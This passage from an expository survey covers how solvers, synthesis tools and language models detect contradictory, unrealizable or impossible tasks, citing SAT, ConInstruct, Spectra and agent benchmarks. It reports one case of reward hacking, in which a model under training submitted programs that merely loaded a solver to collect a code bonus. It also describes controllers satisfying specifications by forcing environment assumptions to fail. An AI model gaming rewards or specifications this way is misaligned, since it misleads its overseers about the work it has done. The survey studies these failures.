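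Whether a program specification can be met is also undecidable in general. Sometimes a search can confirm that a specification is achievable but not that it is unachievable. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns whole numbers satisfying a given polynomial equation. If such numbers exist, trying all the candidates in turn will find them. If they don't, the search never ends. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can tell the two cases apart for every equation.

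These limits seldom matter for the instructions people give agents. A modern solver can easily handle a request with a dozen rules and thirty variables. Translating the request into logic takes more work than searching for a solution, and it goes wrong more often.

### Language models on the solver's own problem

A language model can skip the translation and judge an instruction directly. Several groups have measured how well models reason about many constraints at once by giving them problems that solvers handle, whose correct answers a solver has certified.

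In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) disguised 3-SAT as ordering food for a group. Each person has up to three likes and dislikes in total and is content if the order includes something they like or leaves out something they dislike. The model must find an order that suits everybody or answer that there is none. Each of the roughly 5,000 problems had at most ten dishes, so a program could try every combination instantly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on the easy problems, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. The models did better when many orders would have worked, which suggests they relied partly on luck.

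DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored higher on the hard problems than the other models did on the easy ones. Its written reasoning resembled a solver's search, with guesses, dead ends and returns to earlier choices. It was good at recognising that a suitable order existed, but it often failed to name one.

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models on larger formulas, and GPT-5, from August 2025, did best. They began with 75 variables and five ratios of clauses to variables. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. As a result, many had an accuracy close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5, where nearly all formulas are satisfiable, but most were close to zero at 5.0 and above.

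To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs. They took a contradictory formula and made a small edit, such as negating one variable in one clause, that turned it into a satisfiable one. The two versions look almost identical, so a model can't tell them apart by their general appearance. The score is the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs in which the model judges both formulas correctly:

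ADR = (number of pairs with both verdicts correct) / (number of pairs)

A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% on such pairs and an ADR of 0%. Tossing a coin for each formula also gives 50% accuracy, but an ADR of 25%.

The whole study covered more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. With five to ten variables, the better models scored close to 100% on the ADR. From about 25 variables, performance dropped sharply. Models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20%, which is worse than random guessing, because they were biased towards answering "satisfiable". GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but the latter figure covers only the roughly one-fifth of its runs that finished before the time limit.

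On 2-SAT, GPT-5 stayed accurate up to 50 variables, so the length of the input wasn't the main obstacle. The form of the problem also mattered. GPT-5's ADR fell from 79% to about 27% when Zhang and colleagues converted the 25-variable formulas into an equivalent graph puzzle, in which the model must choose a limited number of points so that every line touches at least one of them.

Newer models do much better on at least one test of this kind. *SATBench* (2025) turns formulas into short stories in which each clause becomes a condition. The best model on its hard contradictory puzzles in 2025 was o4-mini, which scored 65.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, tested more recent models on 525 SATBench puzzles and reported 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but only 56.0% for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures combine satisfiable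 and contradictory puzzles of varying difficulty, so they aren't directly comparable with the 65.0%. Still, a model that always gave the same answer would score only 50% on a balanced set. The steep failures that Zhang and colleagues found probably begin with larger problems in current models.

### Why models miss contradictions

In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) studied cases where five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters falsely claimed that formulas were satisfiable. At difficulty levels where Llama3-70B sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, it solved 52.6% of the satisfiable formulas and 15.9% of the contradictory ones. In 80% of its answers to contradictory formulas, it claimed that a solution existed.

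The models' written reasoning suggests why. Given a contradictory formula, they proposed an assignment, checked it against the clauses and adjusted it repeatedly. This is a reasonable way to find a solution, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. To prove that, a model has to split the problem into cases and derive a contradiction in each. The wrong answers contained less of this case-by-case reasoning than the correct ones.

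Sourav and Balwani then changed the prompt. Llama3-70B originally got 13.3% of a set of contradictory formulas right, and 10.0% when asked to try again carefully. It got 85.0% when told to split into cases, follow the consequences, look for contradictions and claim a solution only after checking a complete one. So the model could do the necessary reasoning but didn't do it without these instructions.

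The experiment has two weaknesses. The successful prompt was longer and more detailed than the plain request to try again, which alone may explain part of the gain. The researchers also used it only on formulas they already knew to be contradictory, so the result doesn't show how often the prompt would make the model report contradictions in formulas that have none.

An agent that starts on an instruction straight away is in much the same position as these models. For example, it drafts an email, compares the draft with the requirements and revises it. If the requirements conflict, each revision fixes one problem and creates another, and the agent may stop at a draft that looks good enough.

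How a formula is written also strongly affects some models. Verma took five formulas about fitting too many items into too few places and made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses, which doesn't change the logic. Llama 3.3 answered all five originals correctly but only 6.7% of the altered versions. It had presumably seen the standard form many times in training. Llama 4 Maverick got none of the originals right and 6.7% of the altered versions, so the effect doesn't appear in all models.

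Verma also found little relation between what is hard for a solver and what is hard for a model. Random formulas with six clauses per variable are among the easiest contradictions for Glucose, but Llama 3.3 recognised only 27% of them and Llama 4 Maverick recognised none. A user therefore can't rely on a model to catch even the contradictions that are easy for a solver.

### Conflicts in ordinary instructions

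Random formulas are a hard test, and few people write instructions that resemble them. At 25 variables, each contradictory formula in the matched pairs had about 88 to 100 clauses, and the contradiction could depend on many of them together, whereas conflicts in everyday instructions usually involve two sentences.

ConInstruct tests this more familiar case. For the dataset, He and colleagues wrote 100 basic instructions for tasks such as emails, stories, plans and reviews, and had GPT-4o add requirements of six kinds: content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. The resulting instructions average 139 words. GPT-4o then wrote further requirements, each contradicting one already present, and human annotators corrected them. Six of the nine types of conflict are between requirements of the same kind, such as two lengths. The other three are between different kinds: keyword and phrase,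 phrase and content, and phrase and style. Adding one conflict at a time produced 864 defective instructions.

When asked whether an instruction contained conflicting requirements, DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) had the highest average F1 score, 91.5%, compared with 87.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters mostly did no better than guessing.

The two leading models made different kinds of errors, which the F1 scores don't show. Every type of conflict was tested against the same 100 sound instructions, so the underlying counts can be worked out from the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fit 12 missed conflicts out of 864 and 26 false alarms. DeepSeek-R1's fit 70 missed conflicts and 8 false alarms. Claude's main weakness was false alarms, the opposite of the bias towards "satisfiable" in the studies with formulas. Some of these may have been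 real conflicts that the annotators overlooked, but an agent that questioned a quarter of all sound instructions would soon annoy its users.

Most models did worse when a conflict crossed two kinds of requirement, as when one sentence bans a word and another prescribes a closing phrase that contains it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, averaged 92.7% on conflicts within one kind and 74.6% on those across kinds. By the same calculation, it detected only 47 of the 100 conflicts between a keyword and a phrase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected all 100. Its average is still slightly lower across kinds (86.3% against 87.7%), but only because two of the cross-kind sets contain fewer conflicts, so the same number of false alarms lowers the score more.

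ConInstruct is easier than real use in some respects. The conflicting requirement always comes at the end of the instruction, every conflict involves just two requirements, and the question tells the model what to look for. *VCIFBench* (2026) instead asked models to carry out 100 contradictory instructions about videos, 30 of which contain a conflict among three requirements. Only 60 of 1,000 responses identified a conflict, but 54 of those named every requirement involved. The test didn't measure how many conflicts the models would have recognised if asked, and ConInstruct's results also show a gap between recognising conflicts and reporting them.

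### Solver, model or both

Once it has the formulas, a solver needs far less computation than a language model. MiniSat, a small solver first published in 2003, supplied the correct answer for every formula in the matched-pair study, including those on which GPT-5 ran out of time. A model uses more computation with every word of reasoning it writes, and the extra computation doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

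Models can check many more kinds of requirements, though. A solver can detect that requirements for five sentences and for ten conflict, but it can't determine whether an apology suits a cheerful tone unless someone has already encoded that knowledge. Most of the requirements in ConInstruct would be awkward to express in any logic. A model can take them as written and apply what it has learned about emails, apologies and tone.

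A solver's wrong verdict is also usually easier to spot than a language model's. If a solver wrongly passes an instruction, the satisfying run usually shows the problem. For example, if the backorder rules hold in a shop without customers, a reader can see that the test has missed the point. If the solver wrongly reports a contradiction, the core shows which formulas to compare with the original sentences. A language model, however, may explain a wrong verdict as fluently and consistently as a right one. *SATBench* found that models often declared a puzzle solvable without giving a valid solution.

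Asking for a proof doesn't fully solve this, because a model's proof can be wrong too. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing proofs in a simple formal language that a program could check. On one of the basic tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. Models often included a faulty step that they rejected when shown it alone. The checking program is useful because it catches such steps every time.

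A user can get some of the same protection without formal logic by asking the model for evidence that is easy to check. If the model judges the requirements consistent, it should give an example that meets them all, and a program can count the example's sentences and search it for banned words. If the model judges them contradictory, it should quote the smallest set of requirements that clash. A person can assess two quoted sentences in seconds. A solver could also check them, and only those two sentences would need a faithful translation.

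A model can also learn to call a solver itself. Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, to write a program for one of five solvers and base its answer on the output. To discourage guessing, the training gave the model 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong one. The model received another point if its formula was logically equivalent to the one behind the puzzle. The trained model reached 97.2% on SATBench, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. The same model trained to use tools, but without any special incentive to use solvers, reached 83.5%.

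Without the point for equivalence, the model sometimes submitted a program that only loaded the solver and printed a message, which was enough to earn a small bonus for working code. Accuracy was 91.2%, but only 80.6% of the formulas matched the puzzle, so at least a tenth of the answers were correct even though their formulas were not. With the extra point, 94.0% of the formulas matched. SATBench is a favourable setting for this because its training puzzles are like its test puzzles and every story comes from a known formula, whereas a user's email has no such reference formula.

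When a model translates an instruction into formulas, a contradiction in them may come from the translation or from the instruction itself. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) returns the core (the constraints that conflict) to the model and has it decide which. The model should correct any constraint that misstates the problem. If all of them are faithful, it should leave them alone, and the system reports that the problem has no solution. This is safer than telling the model to remove the contradiction. But a model biased towards "satisfiable" may still tend to treat the translation as the error, and a user who sees only the final answer would never learn that the model had made this choice.

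## Whether any agent could meet the requirements

A specification that passes the test for contradiction has at least one run that satisfies it. It is realizable only if the agent can ensure that every run satisfies it, whatever the environment does.

Early researchers overlooked this difference. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recalls that around 1981 Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson each concluded that a specification is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable. Their conclusion holds only if the environment cooperates fully. By the end of the 1980s, Amir Pnueli, who had introduced temporal logic for specifying such systems, and his student Roni Rosner were treating the environment as an opponent.

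### A game against the environment

The agent plays a game with endless rounds against its environment. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs, such as whether an order arrives and whether there is stock. The agent then chooses its outputs, such as whether to place the order on backorder. These choices form a run, and the agent wins if the run satisfies the specification. A strategy is a rule that picks the agent's next output based on everything that has happened so far. The specification is realizable if the agent has a strategy that wins whatever inputs the environment chooses.

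Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* traces the history of the problem from 1957, when Alonzo Church asked how to derive a circuit from a logical description of its behaviour. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game between the agent and its environment. One player always has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory, and an algorithm can find it. If the specification is realizable, a checker can therefore produce the agent's winning strategy, which is a working program. If it isn't, the checker can produce the environment's counterstrategy, a plan that defeats every possible agent.

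For the two backorder rules, G((order ∧ ¬stock) → backorder) and G(¬backorder), the environment's counterstrategy is to send one order for an item that is out of stock. If the agent backorders the item, it breaks the second rule, and if it doesn't, it breaks the first. The rules passed the test for contradiction only because the solver could choose a history without such orders, whereas in the game the environment decides whether they occur.

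A program can check whether any agent could meet the requirements, and it doesn't need to try every strategy. For rules that must hold at every step, it starts with all the situations in which no rule is broken. It then removes each situation where the environment can make a move that leaves the agent no reply within the set, and repeats this until no more can be removed. If the agent can start in one of the remaining situations, it can keep following the rules by staying within the set. With the backorder rules, the first pass removes every situation, because an out-of-stock order can always come next and no reply to it obeys the rules.

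Goals that must be reached repeatedly need a longer calculation. The program works backwards from the goal, adding the situations from which the agent can guarantee getting closer to it. Pnueli applies this to an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. The arbiter may never serve both at once, and it can't take the resource back from a client that is still requesting it. The arbiter can guarantee service to either client alone, but the strategy the program finds for the first client never serves the second. No strategy can guarantee service to both, because whichever client gets the resource may keep it forever.

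### Requirements that need foresight

The backorder rules fail because one input has no correct answer. Other specifications have a correct answer to every input, but the agent has to give it too early. Suppose a warehouse must bring out a packing crate exactly one step before each order:

G(crate ↔ X order)

The sign ↔ means "if and only if". The requirement is satisfiable because every sequence of orders has a matching sequence of crates, which anyone could write down by looking back at the day's orders. But the agent must act before it sees the order, so an order can come whenever no crate is out and fail to come whenever one is. Pnueli says such a specification "requires clairvoyance". People give agents instructions like this without noticing, for example when they ask an agent to send reminders only to customers who will not pay on time.

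The environment has to react to what the agent does to make it break the crate rule, but the same order makes every agent fail the backorder rules. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe tools that look for a fixed sequence of inputs for which no outputs meet the requirements. Such a sequence is easier to read than a full counterstrategy, but it is hard to compute and doesn't exist for requirements like the crate rule.

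An even weaker crate rule is F(crate ↔ X order), which requires only one correct prediction, at any time. The requirement is still unachievable, because the environment can always do the opposite of what the agent predicts. However, no finite set of test order histories, however large, can prove this. An agent that knows the set can watch until it recognises which history it is in, and then it knows the next order. Kress-Gazit and Torfah make this argument about a similar specification.

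### What solving the game costs

Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, proved that deciding whether any agent could meet requirements written in linear temporal logic (LTL) is 2EXPTIME-complete. The time needed can grow like 2^(2^n), where n is the length of the formula. For n = 10, that number has 309 digits. Computer scientists have proved that 2EXPTIME-complete problems have no fast general method, which they only believe about NP-complete problems.

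The two exponentials come from two translations. The checker first turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and accepts the run if it satisfies the formula. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and it may guess what will happen later. Because the agent in the game must act before the future is settled, a second translation removes the guesses, which can make the automaton exponentially larger again.

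According to Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, this result discouraged many practitioners from even trying. Their own approach restricts what people may write. In the fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", the central condition has the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

GF p means that p holds infinitely often. The conditions on the left are assumptions about the environment, and those on the right are guarantees the agent must provide. A GR(1) specification also defines how the environment and the agent may start and which moves each may make from one step to the next. The whole condition means that if the environment behaves as assumed, the agent behaves as required.

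Solving such a game takes on the order of mnN² operations, where N is the number of states and each operation handles a whole set of states at once. This is polynomial in the number of states but not in the length of the specification, because each extra true-or-false variable doubles N. Thirty variables allow about a billion states. Bloem and colleagues still derived a working arbiter for a bus that connects components on commercial chips.

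Many ordinary requirements fit the fragment after a small change. For example, "every request is eventually answered", G(request → F answer), fits if the checker adds a variable that is on while a request is waiting and requires that variable to be off infinitely often. The fragment can't express everything in LTL, and it assumes a single agent that sees all the inputs.

### Finding the guarantees at fault

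Someone who learns only that a specification is unrealizable is in much the same position as someone who learns only that forty requirements are contradictory. Cores help here too. An unrealizable core is a subset of the guarantees that no agent can provide, but which becomes achievable if any one of them is dropped. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, use a lift with three floors as their example. Its guarantees are:

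- The lift starts on floor 1.
- It moves at most one floor at a time.
- It does not move up when no button is pressed.
- It eventually answers every request.
- It visits every floor again and again.

The assumptions are that a pressed button stays on until the lift arrives and then goes off. The full listing counts requests and visits separately for each floor, so there are nine guarantees. No lift can meet all nine, though Maoz and Shalom remark that the reason is hard to see.

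Their program finds a core of three guarantees: the lift starts on floor 1, doesn't move up without a request, and visits floor 2 again and again. The counterstrategy is easy to find from these three alone. Nobody ever presses a button, so the lift never leaves floor 1.

In the least obvious of the five other cores, the lift may start on any floor, but it must answer requests from floor 1, move one floor at a time, not move up without a request, and keep visiting floor 3. If somebody on floor 1 presses the button and waits for the lift to arrive, and nobody presses a button after that, the lift can use that last request to climb to floor 2, but it never gets back to floor 3.

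The rule against moving up without a request is the only guarantee that all six cores share, so a user who wants to make the specification achievable by changing just one guarantee has to change that one. To find shared guarantees, the program takes one core and removes each of its guarantees in turn from the full specification. If the remaining specification is achievable, the removed guarantee belongs to every core. Otherwise, the remaining specification contains another core, and the program searches for it.

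Maoz and Shalom tested their methods on 227 specifications that third-year computer science students had written for Lego robots. Of these, 40 were unrealizable. The cores typically contained just under a fifth of the guarantees, roughly 5 out of 25. Of the 40 unrealizable specifications, 28 had more than one core and nine had at least ten, so a user who is shown only one core will often fix it and find that the specification is still unrealizable. The program found all the cores within ten minutes for 36 of the 40. The students had no experience of writing temporal logic, so engineers might make different mistakes. Maoz and Shalom also didn't test whether people find the cores helpful.

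The counterstrategy shows how the environment wins, which the core doesn't. The students' specifications and the lift use Spectra, a language for GR(1) specifications that comes with checking tools. Maoz and Ringert's *Spectra* (2019) explains that the tools highlight a core in the text of the specification and can also print a counterstrategy. A printed counterstrategy can become too large to read because it must cover every move the agent could make, so the tools also offer a condensed version, with notes on how the environment forces the violation, and let the engineer play through it step by step.

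### Adding assumptions or weakening guarantees

An unrealizable specification can be repaired from either side. For the backorder rules, the user could add the assumption that nobody orders what is out of stock, G(order → stock). Or the user could weaken the first rule so that the system may also decline the order:

G((order ∧ ¬stock) → (backorder ∨ decline))

Both versions are realizable. The first makes a claim about customers that may be false, and the second changes what the shop does. A solver can't choose between them because the formulas don't show what customers are like or whether the shop minds turning them away.

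Several groups have automated the search for assumptions. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute an assumption that restricts only the environment and is as weak as possible, because weaker assumptions are more likely to be true. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, object that the result is an automaton, which a user may not be able to interpret. Their program produces short formulas instead. It computes a counterstrategy, finds statements that are true throughout it, and proposes the negation of each as an assumption. The user chooses which variables the assumptions may mention.

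One of their examples is a system with a request signal and a clear signal. The system must answer every request with a grant, and it must issue a valid grant again and again. But it may not issue a grant just after a clear signal, and no grant is valid while the clear signal is on. The environment wins by keeping both signals on forever. One assumption the program generates is that the request signal goes off again and again. This stops the environment from keeping both signals on, but it still wins by leaving the clear signal on and switching the request signal on and off. The search has to continue until it reaches an assumption about the clear signal.

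A repair that works may still be wrong for the user, so it helps to have several to choose from. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) presents two algorithms. The first always finds a repair if there is one, but offers only that one. The second can suggest many, but sometimes fails to find a repair that exists.

Weakening a guarantee carries its own risk. Maoz and Ringert describe a Lego forklift whose original instructions included "always keep on delivering cargo". No controller can promise that, since obstacles may keep blocking the way. They weakened the guarantee to

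GF(dropping ∨ emergency ∨ obstacle)

This requires that, again and again, the forklift drops off its cargo, the emergency switch is on, or an obstacle is in the way. The new version is achievable, but it may allow more than its writers intended. If an obstacle appears briefly once an hour, the formula is satisfied even if the forklift never delivers anything.

### Winning by making the assumptions false

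More seriously, adding assumptions can let the agent satisfy the specification without providing any of the guarantees. The specification has the form "assumptions imply guarantees", which is true whenever an assumption is false, so the agent only needs to make one assumption false.

Suppose a shop's agent must ship goods again and again (GF ship), and can ship only what a supplier has delivered. The user assumes that the supplier delivers again and again (GF delivery) and that it delivers nothing until the agent has opened an account. The sensible strategy is to open the account, wait for deliveries and ship the goods. But an agent that never opens the account also meets the specification, because no goods arrive, which makes the assumption about deliveries false, and the agent has to ship only if the assumptions hold.

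Programs that derive strategies from specifications do this in practice. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. It has to pass through a narrow middle section, where the other robot could block it forever, so the specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners. The designers wanted the controlled robot to wait for the other one to pass and then continue to its own goal.

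The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. Once the other robot has moved to the upper part of the maze, the controlled robot goes to the lower left corner and stays there. The other robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption fails. If the other robot hesitates at the start, the controlled robot stays in the middle passage instead. The strategy is formally correct, even though the controlled robot stops visiting its own corners in both cases.

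Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli introduced a test for this problem in 2010. Assumptions are well-separated if the agent can never force the environment to break them, whatever situation the two have reached. To check this, a program replaces the guarantees with an impossible one, such as "false holds again and again", and solves the game again. The agent can then win only by making an assumption fail. If it can win from at least one situation that can arise, the assumptions are not well-separated.

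In the shop, the agent wins this altered game from the start by not opening an account. The user can fix the problem by making the assumption conditional, so that the supplier delivers again and again once the account is open. Then no assumption fails if the agent never opens the account, so it still has to ship.

Maoz and Ringert (2016) developed the test further in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*. Their methods produce a strategy showing how the agent can force the violation, and a minimal set of assumptions that makes the violation possible. In their later description of Spectra, they report that the problem is common in the specifications they examined.

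A tool can also rule out such strategies without changing the specification. Majumdar and colleagues require that the environment can always still meet its assumptions. Their algorithm produces the intended behaviour in the maze and has the same worst-case complexity as the usual method. Engineers can't get this effect by adding another LTL formula, because whether the other robot *could* still reach its corner depends on all the ways the play might continue, and an LTL formula describes one run at a time. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) also construct controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where the specification would let them.

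### Robots that explain why a task is unachievable

Most people who give a robot a task can't read a core or a counterstrategy. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2013) point out in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* that these users often can't tell in advance whether the task is feasible either. Robot software commonly changes the plan when a failure occurs, which doesn't show whether any plan would have worked.

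Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, built a system that explains in plain English why a robot can't do a task. The user describes the task in English, for instance for a hospital robot, and the system translates it into a formal specification. If the specification is achievable, the system produces a controller that is guaranteed to meet it. Otherwise it tells the user what stands in the way, and the user can ask further questions to narrow down the cause and arrive at a task the robot can do. This was one of the first systems to connect ordinary language with formal checks in both directions. It handles a narrower range of language than today's language models, but it never starts a task it has found to be unachievable.

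Another way to explain the problem is through a game that the user loses. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a tool in which the user plays the robot and tries to complete the task, while the program plays the environment. The tool also highlights the parts of the specification that cause the problem. After a few attempts, the user has seen the counterstrategy without reading any logic.

For an agent that takes written instructions, a short question would often be enough. The agent could take the clashing sentences from the core and the circumstances in which they clash from the counterstrategy. In the shop, it could ask, "You want out-of-stock orders placed on backorder, but you also want no backorders. What should I do when someone orders an item we don't have?"

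### The model of the environment

All these verdicts depend on a description of the environment, which someone has to write and which must state who controls what. For example, the two backorder rules would be realizable if the agent could keep the shelves full or close the shop to new orders. A language model that translates an instruction into logic has to sort the variables into inputs and outputs, and misclassifying one variable can reverse the verdict.

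The description must also state what the agent knows when it acts. For example, an agent that sees an order before acting can easily bring out a crate at the same step as the order, but an agent that must decide before seeing the order can't guarantee this.

If the description gives the environment too much freedom, the checker will reject instructions that work in practice. The lift fails only if people stop pressing buttons, which may never happen while the building is in use. If the user adds the assumption that people keep pressing buttons, the lift's guarantees become achievable. An unrealizable verdict therefore often identifies a situation to ask the user about, and an added assumption may be the only change the instruction needs.

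Assuming too much is more dangerous. Suppose the shop relies on nobody ordering what is out of stock. Once a customer does, the implication is true whatever the agent does next, so the guarantee no longer covers any of its behaviour, including how it handles other customers' orders. Spectra's stricter condition requires the agent to obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own, so the agent can't break a rule early because it expects an assumption to fail later. But this condition offers no protection after an assumption has actually failed.

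Unstated physical facts can also cause failures. Maoz and Ringert's forklift had a controller that provably met its specification, but the forklift picked up cargo while already carrying some, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. They then added a rule that the forklift may lift only when it is empty.

Engineers can find and add such rules because a forklift has only a few sensors and motors. An agent that works in a web browser deals with shops, forms and other people's software, and nobody has listed everything these might do. Without that list there is no game to solve, so the agent has to judge from what it sees on the screen whether a task can be done.

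## Whether agents notice that a task cannot be done

A program can determine whether a task is possible if it has a complete description of the environment and nothing in it acts on its own. Computer scientists call this a planning problem, which consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before the agent can take it) and effects. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Because the agent has no opponent, any task that isn't contradictory is also realizable.

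### Proving that there is no plan

Anyone can check a plan by going through its steps. But when a planner, a program that searches for plans, reports that none exists, there are no steps to go through. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed a certificate for this case. It is a set of states with three properties:

- The starting state is in the set.
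- No goal state is in the set.
- No action leads out of the set.

An agent that starts in such a set never leaves it and so never reaches the goal. A problem therefore has a certificate only if it is unsolvable, and every unsolvable problem has one because the states that the agent can reach from the start form such a set.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives an example of how short a certificate can be. A robot with two grippers has to carry balls from one room to another. It can pick up a ball only with a free gripper and put down only a ball it is holding. At the start, neither gripper is free, but neither is holding a ball. The certificate is the set of states in which this is still true and every ball is in its original place. The robot can only move between rooms, which never takes it out of this set, so it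 can never move a ball. The same argument works for a thousand balls.

Eriksson and colleagues tested their certificates on 702 unsolvable problems. With the better of two search methods, their planner proved 223 of them unsolvable. A version that also wrote certificates proved 191 within the same limits. A separate program confirmed 155 of those certificates and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, note that a certificate can be exponentially longer than the problem in the worst case. They translate problems whose actions take time and overlap into another formalism, so their certificate proves the original problem unsolvable only if the translation is correct.

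### Language models on the same problems

A language model usually answers with a plan whether or not one exists. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. The model solved 97.8% of 600 solvable problems. The researchers then made 100 problems impossible by adding a requirement about which block must be on which. The model recognised that 27 of these were impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. The goals contradict the rules of stacking, so the model could have rejected them without searching for a plan.

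When Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the problems with random names, o1-preview recognised only 16% of the impossible ones. It also wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models rarely made this error because they almost never called any problem impossible.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found the same reluctance in four models that don't reason at length, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models recognised the impossibility in 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable problems and wrongly gave up in only 1 of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones. Among models that had to write the whole plan in advance, one of the ten problems, gripper, accounted for 13 of the 22 successes, and the models recognised the impossibility in about 4% of attempts at the other nine. Models that acted step by step could safely inspect the current state before each action, but did so only 7.3%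 of the time.

These models are old. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) covers models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and reports that frontier models rival state-of-the-art planners at finding plans. But it prompts models only for a plan, so they have no way to answer that none exists.

Agents that plan better aren't necessarily better at recognizing that a task can't be done. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derived 400 unsolvable cases from 100 ordinary tasks by adding contradictory constraints or removing necessary information, tools or images. The table gives the percentage of these cases that each model refused.

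| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

GPT-5 wrote correct plans for 74.5% of ordinary tasks and GPT-4o for 19.5%, yet they refused contradictory tasks about equally often. All four models did much worse when information was missing than when constraints contradicted each other. A contradiction is visible in the text, but to notice missing information a model has to work out what the task needs.

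### Taking away a tool that the task needs

The largest test of whether tool-using agents notice impossible tasks is *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026). It uses a method called FeasiGen, which automatically turns possible tasks into impossible ones. The researchers started with 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks, each with a fixed list of tools. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the tasks and recorded which tools each successful run used. They assumed that a tool used in every successful run of a task was indispensable and removed it. For example, if all three models used the payment tool to buy something, the new version of the task has no payment tool.

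This produced 1,036 tasks. Cheng and colleagues then measured how often nine models continued when they should have stopped. The averages below give the four benchmarks equal weight. The last column covers only τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines.

| Model | Original tasks completed | Wrongly continued | Wrongly continued on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 35.5% |
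| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.4% | 61.1% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 97.2% |

The models complete similar shares of the original tasks but differ by a factor of three in how often they wrongly continue. On τ-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopped on only one of 107 tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's long conversations, in which each step depends on earlier ones, make a missing tool harder to notice. An agent may have many steps to complete before it reaches the one that needs the tool.

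Extended reasoning helped two of the three Qwen models tested with it, cutting the rate by 14.6 points in each. For the largest model, the rate rose from 40.0% to 44.7%. With reasoning on, that model tended to suggest outside services the user could try, instead of replying that it had no suitable tool, as it did without reasoning.

Splitting the work between two models, so that a planner works out what the task requires before an executor calls any tools, seemed to help much more. In the headline result, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly continued on 54.6% of tasks when working alone and 17.5% when GPT-5.5 did the planning. Cheng and colleagues describe this fall as a change in the average, but neither figure is an average across models. GPT-5.5 alone wrongly continued on 23.5% of tasks, so much of the fall could come from letting the better model decide whether to continue.

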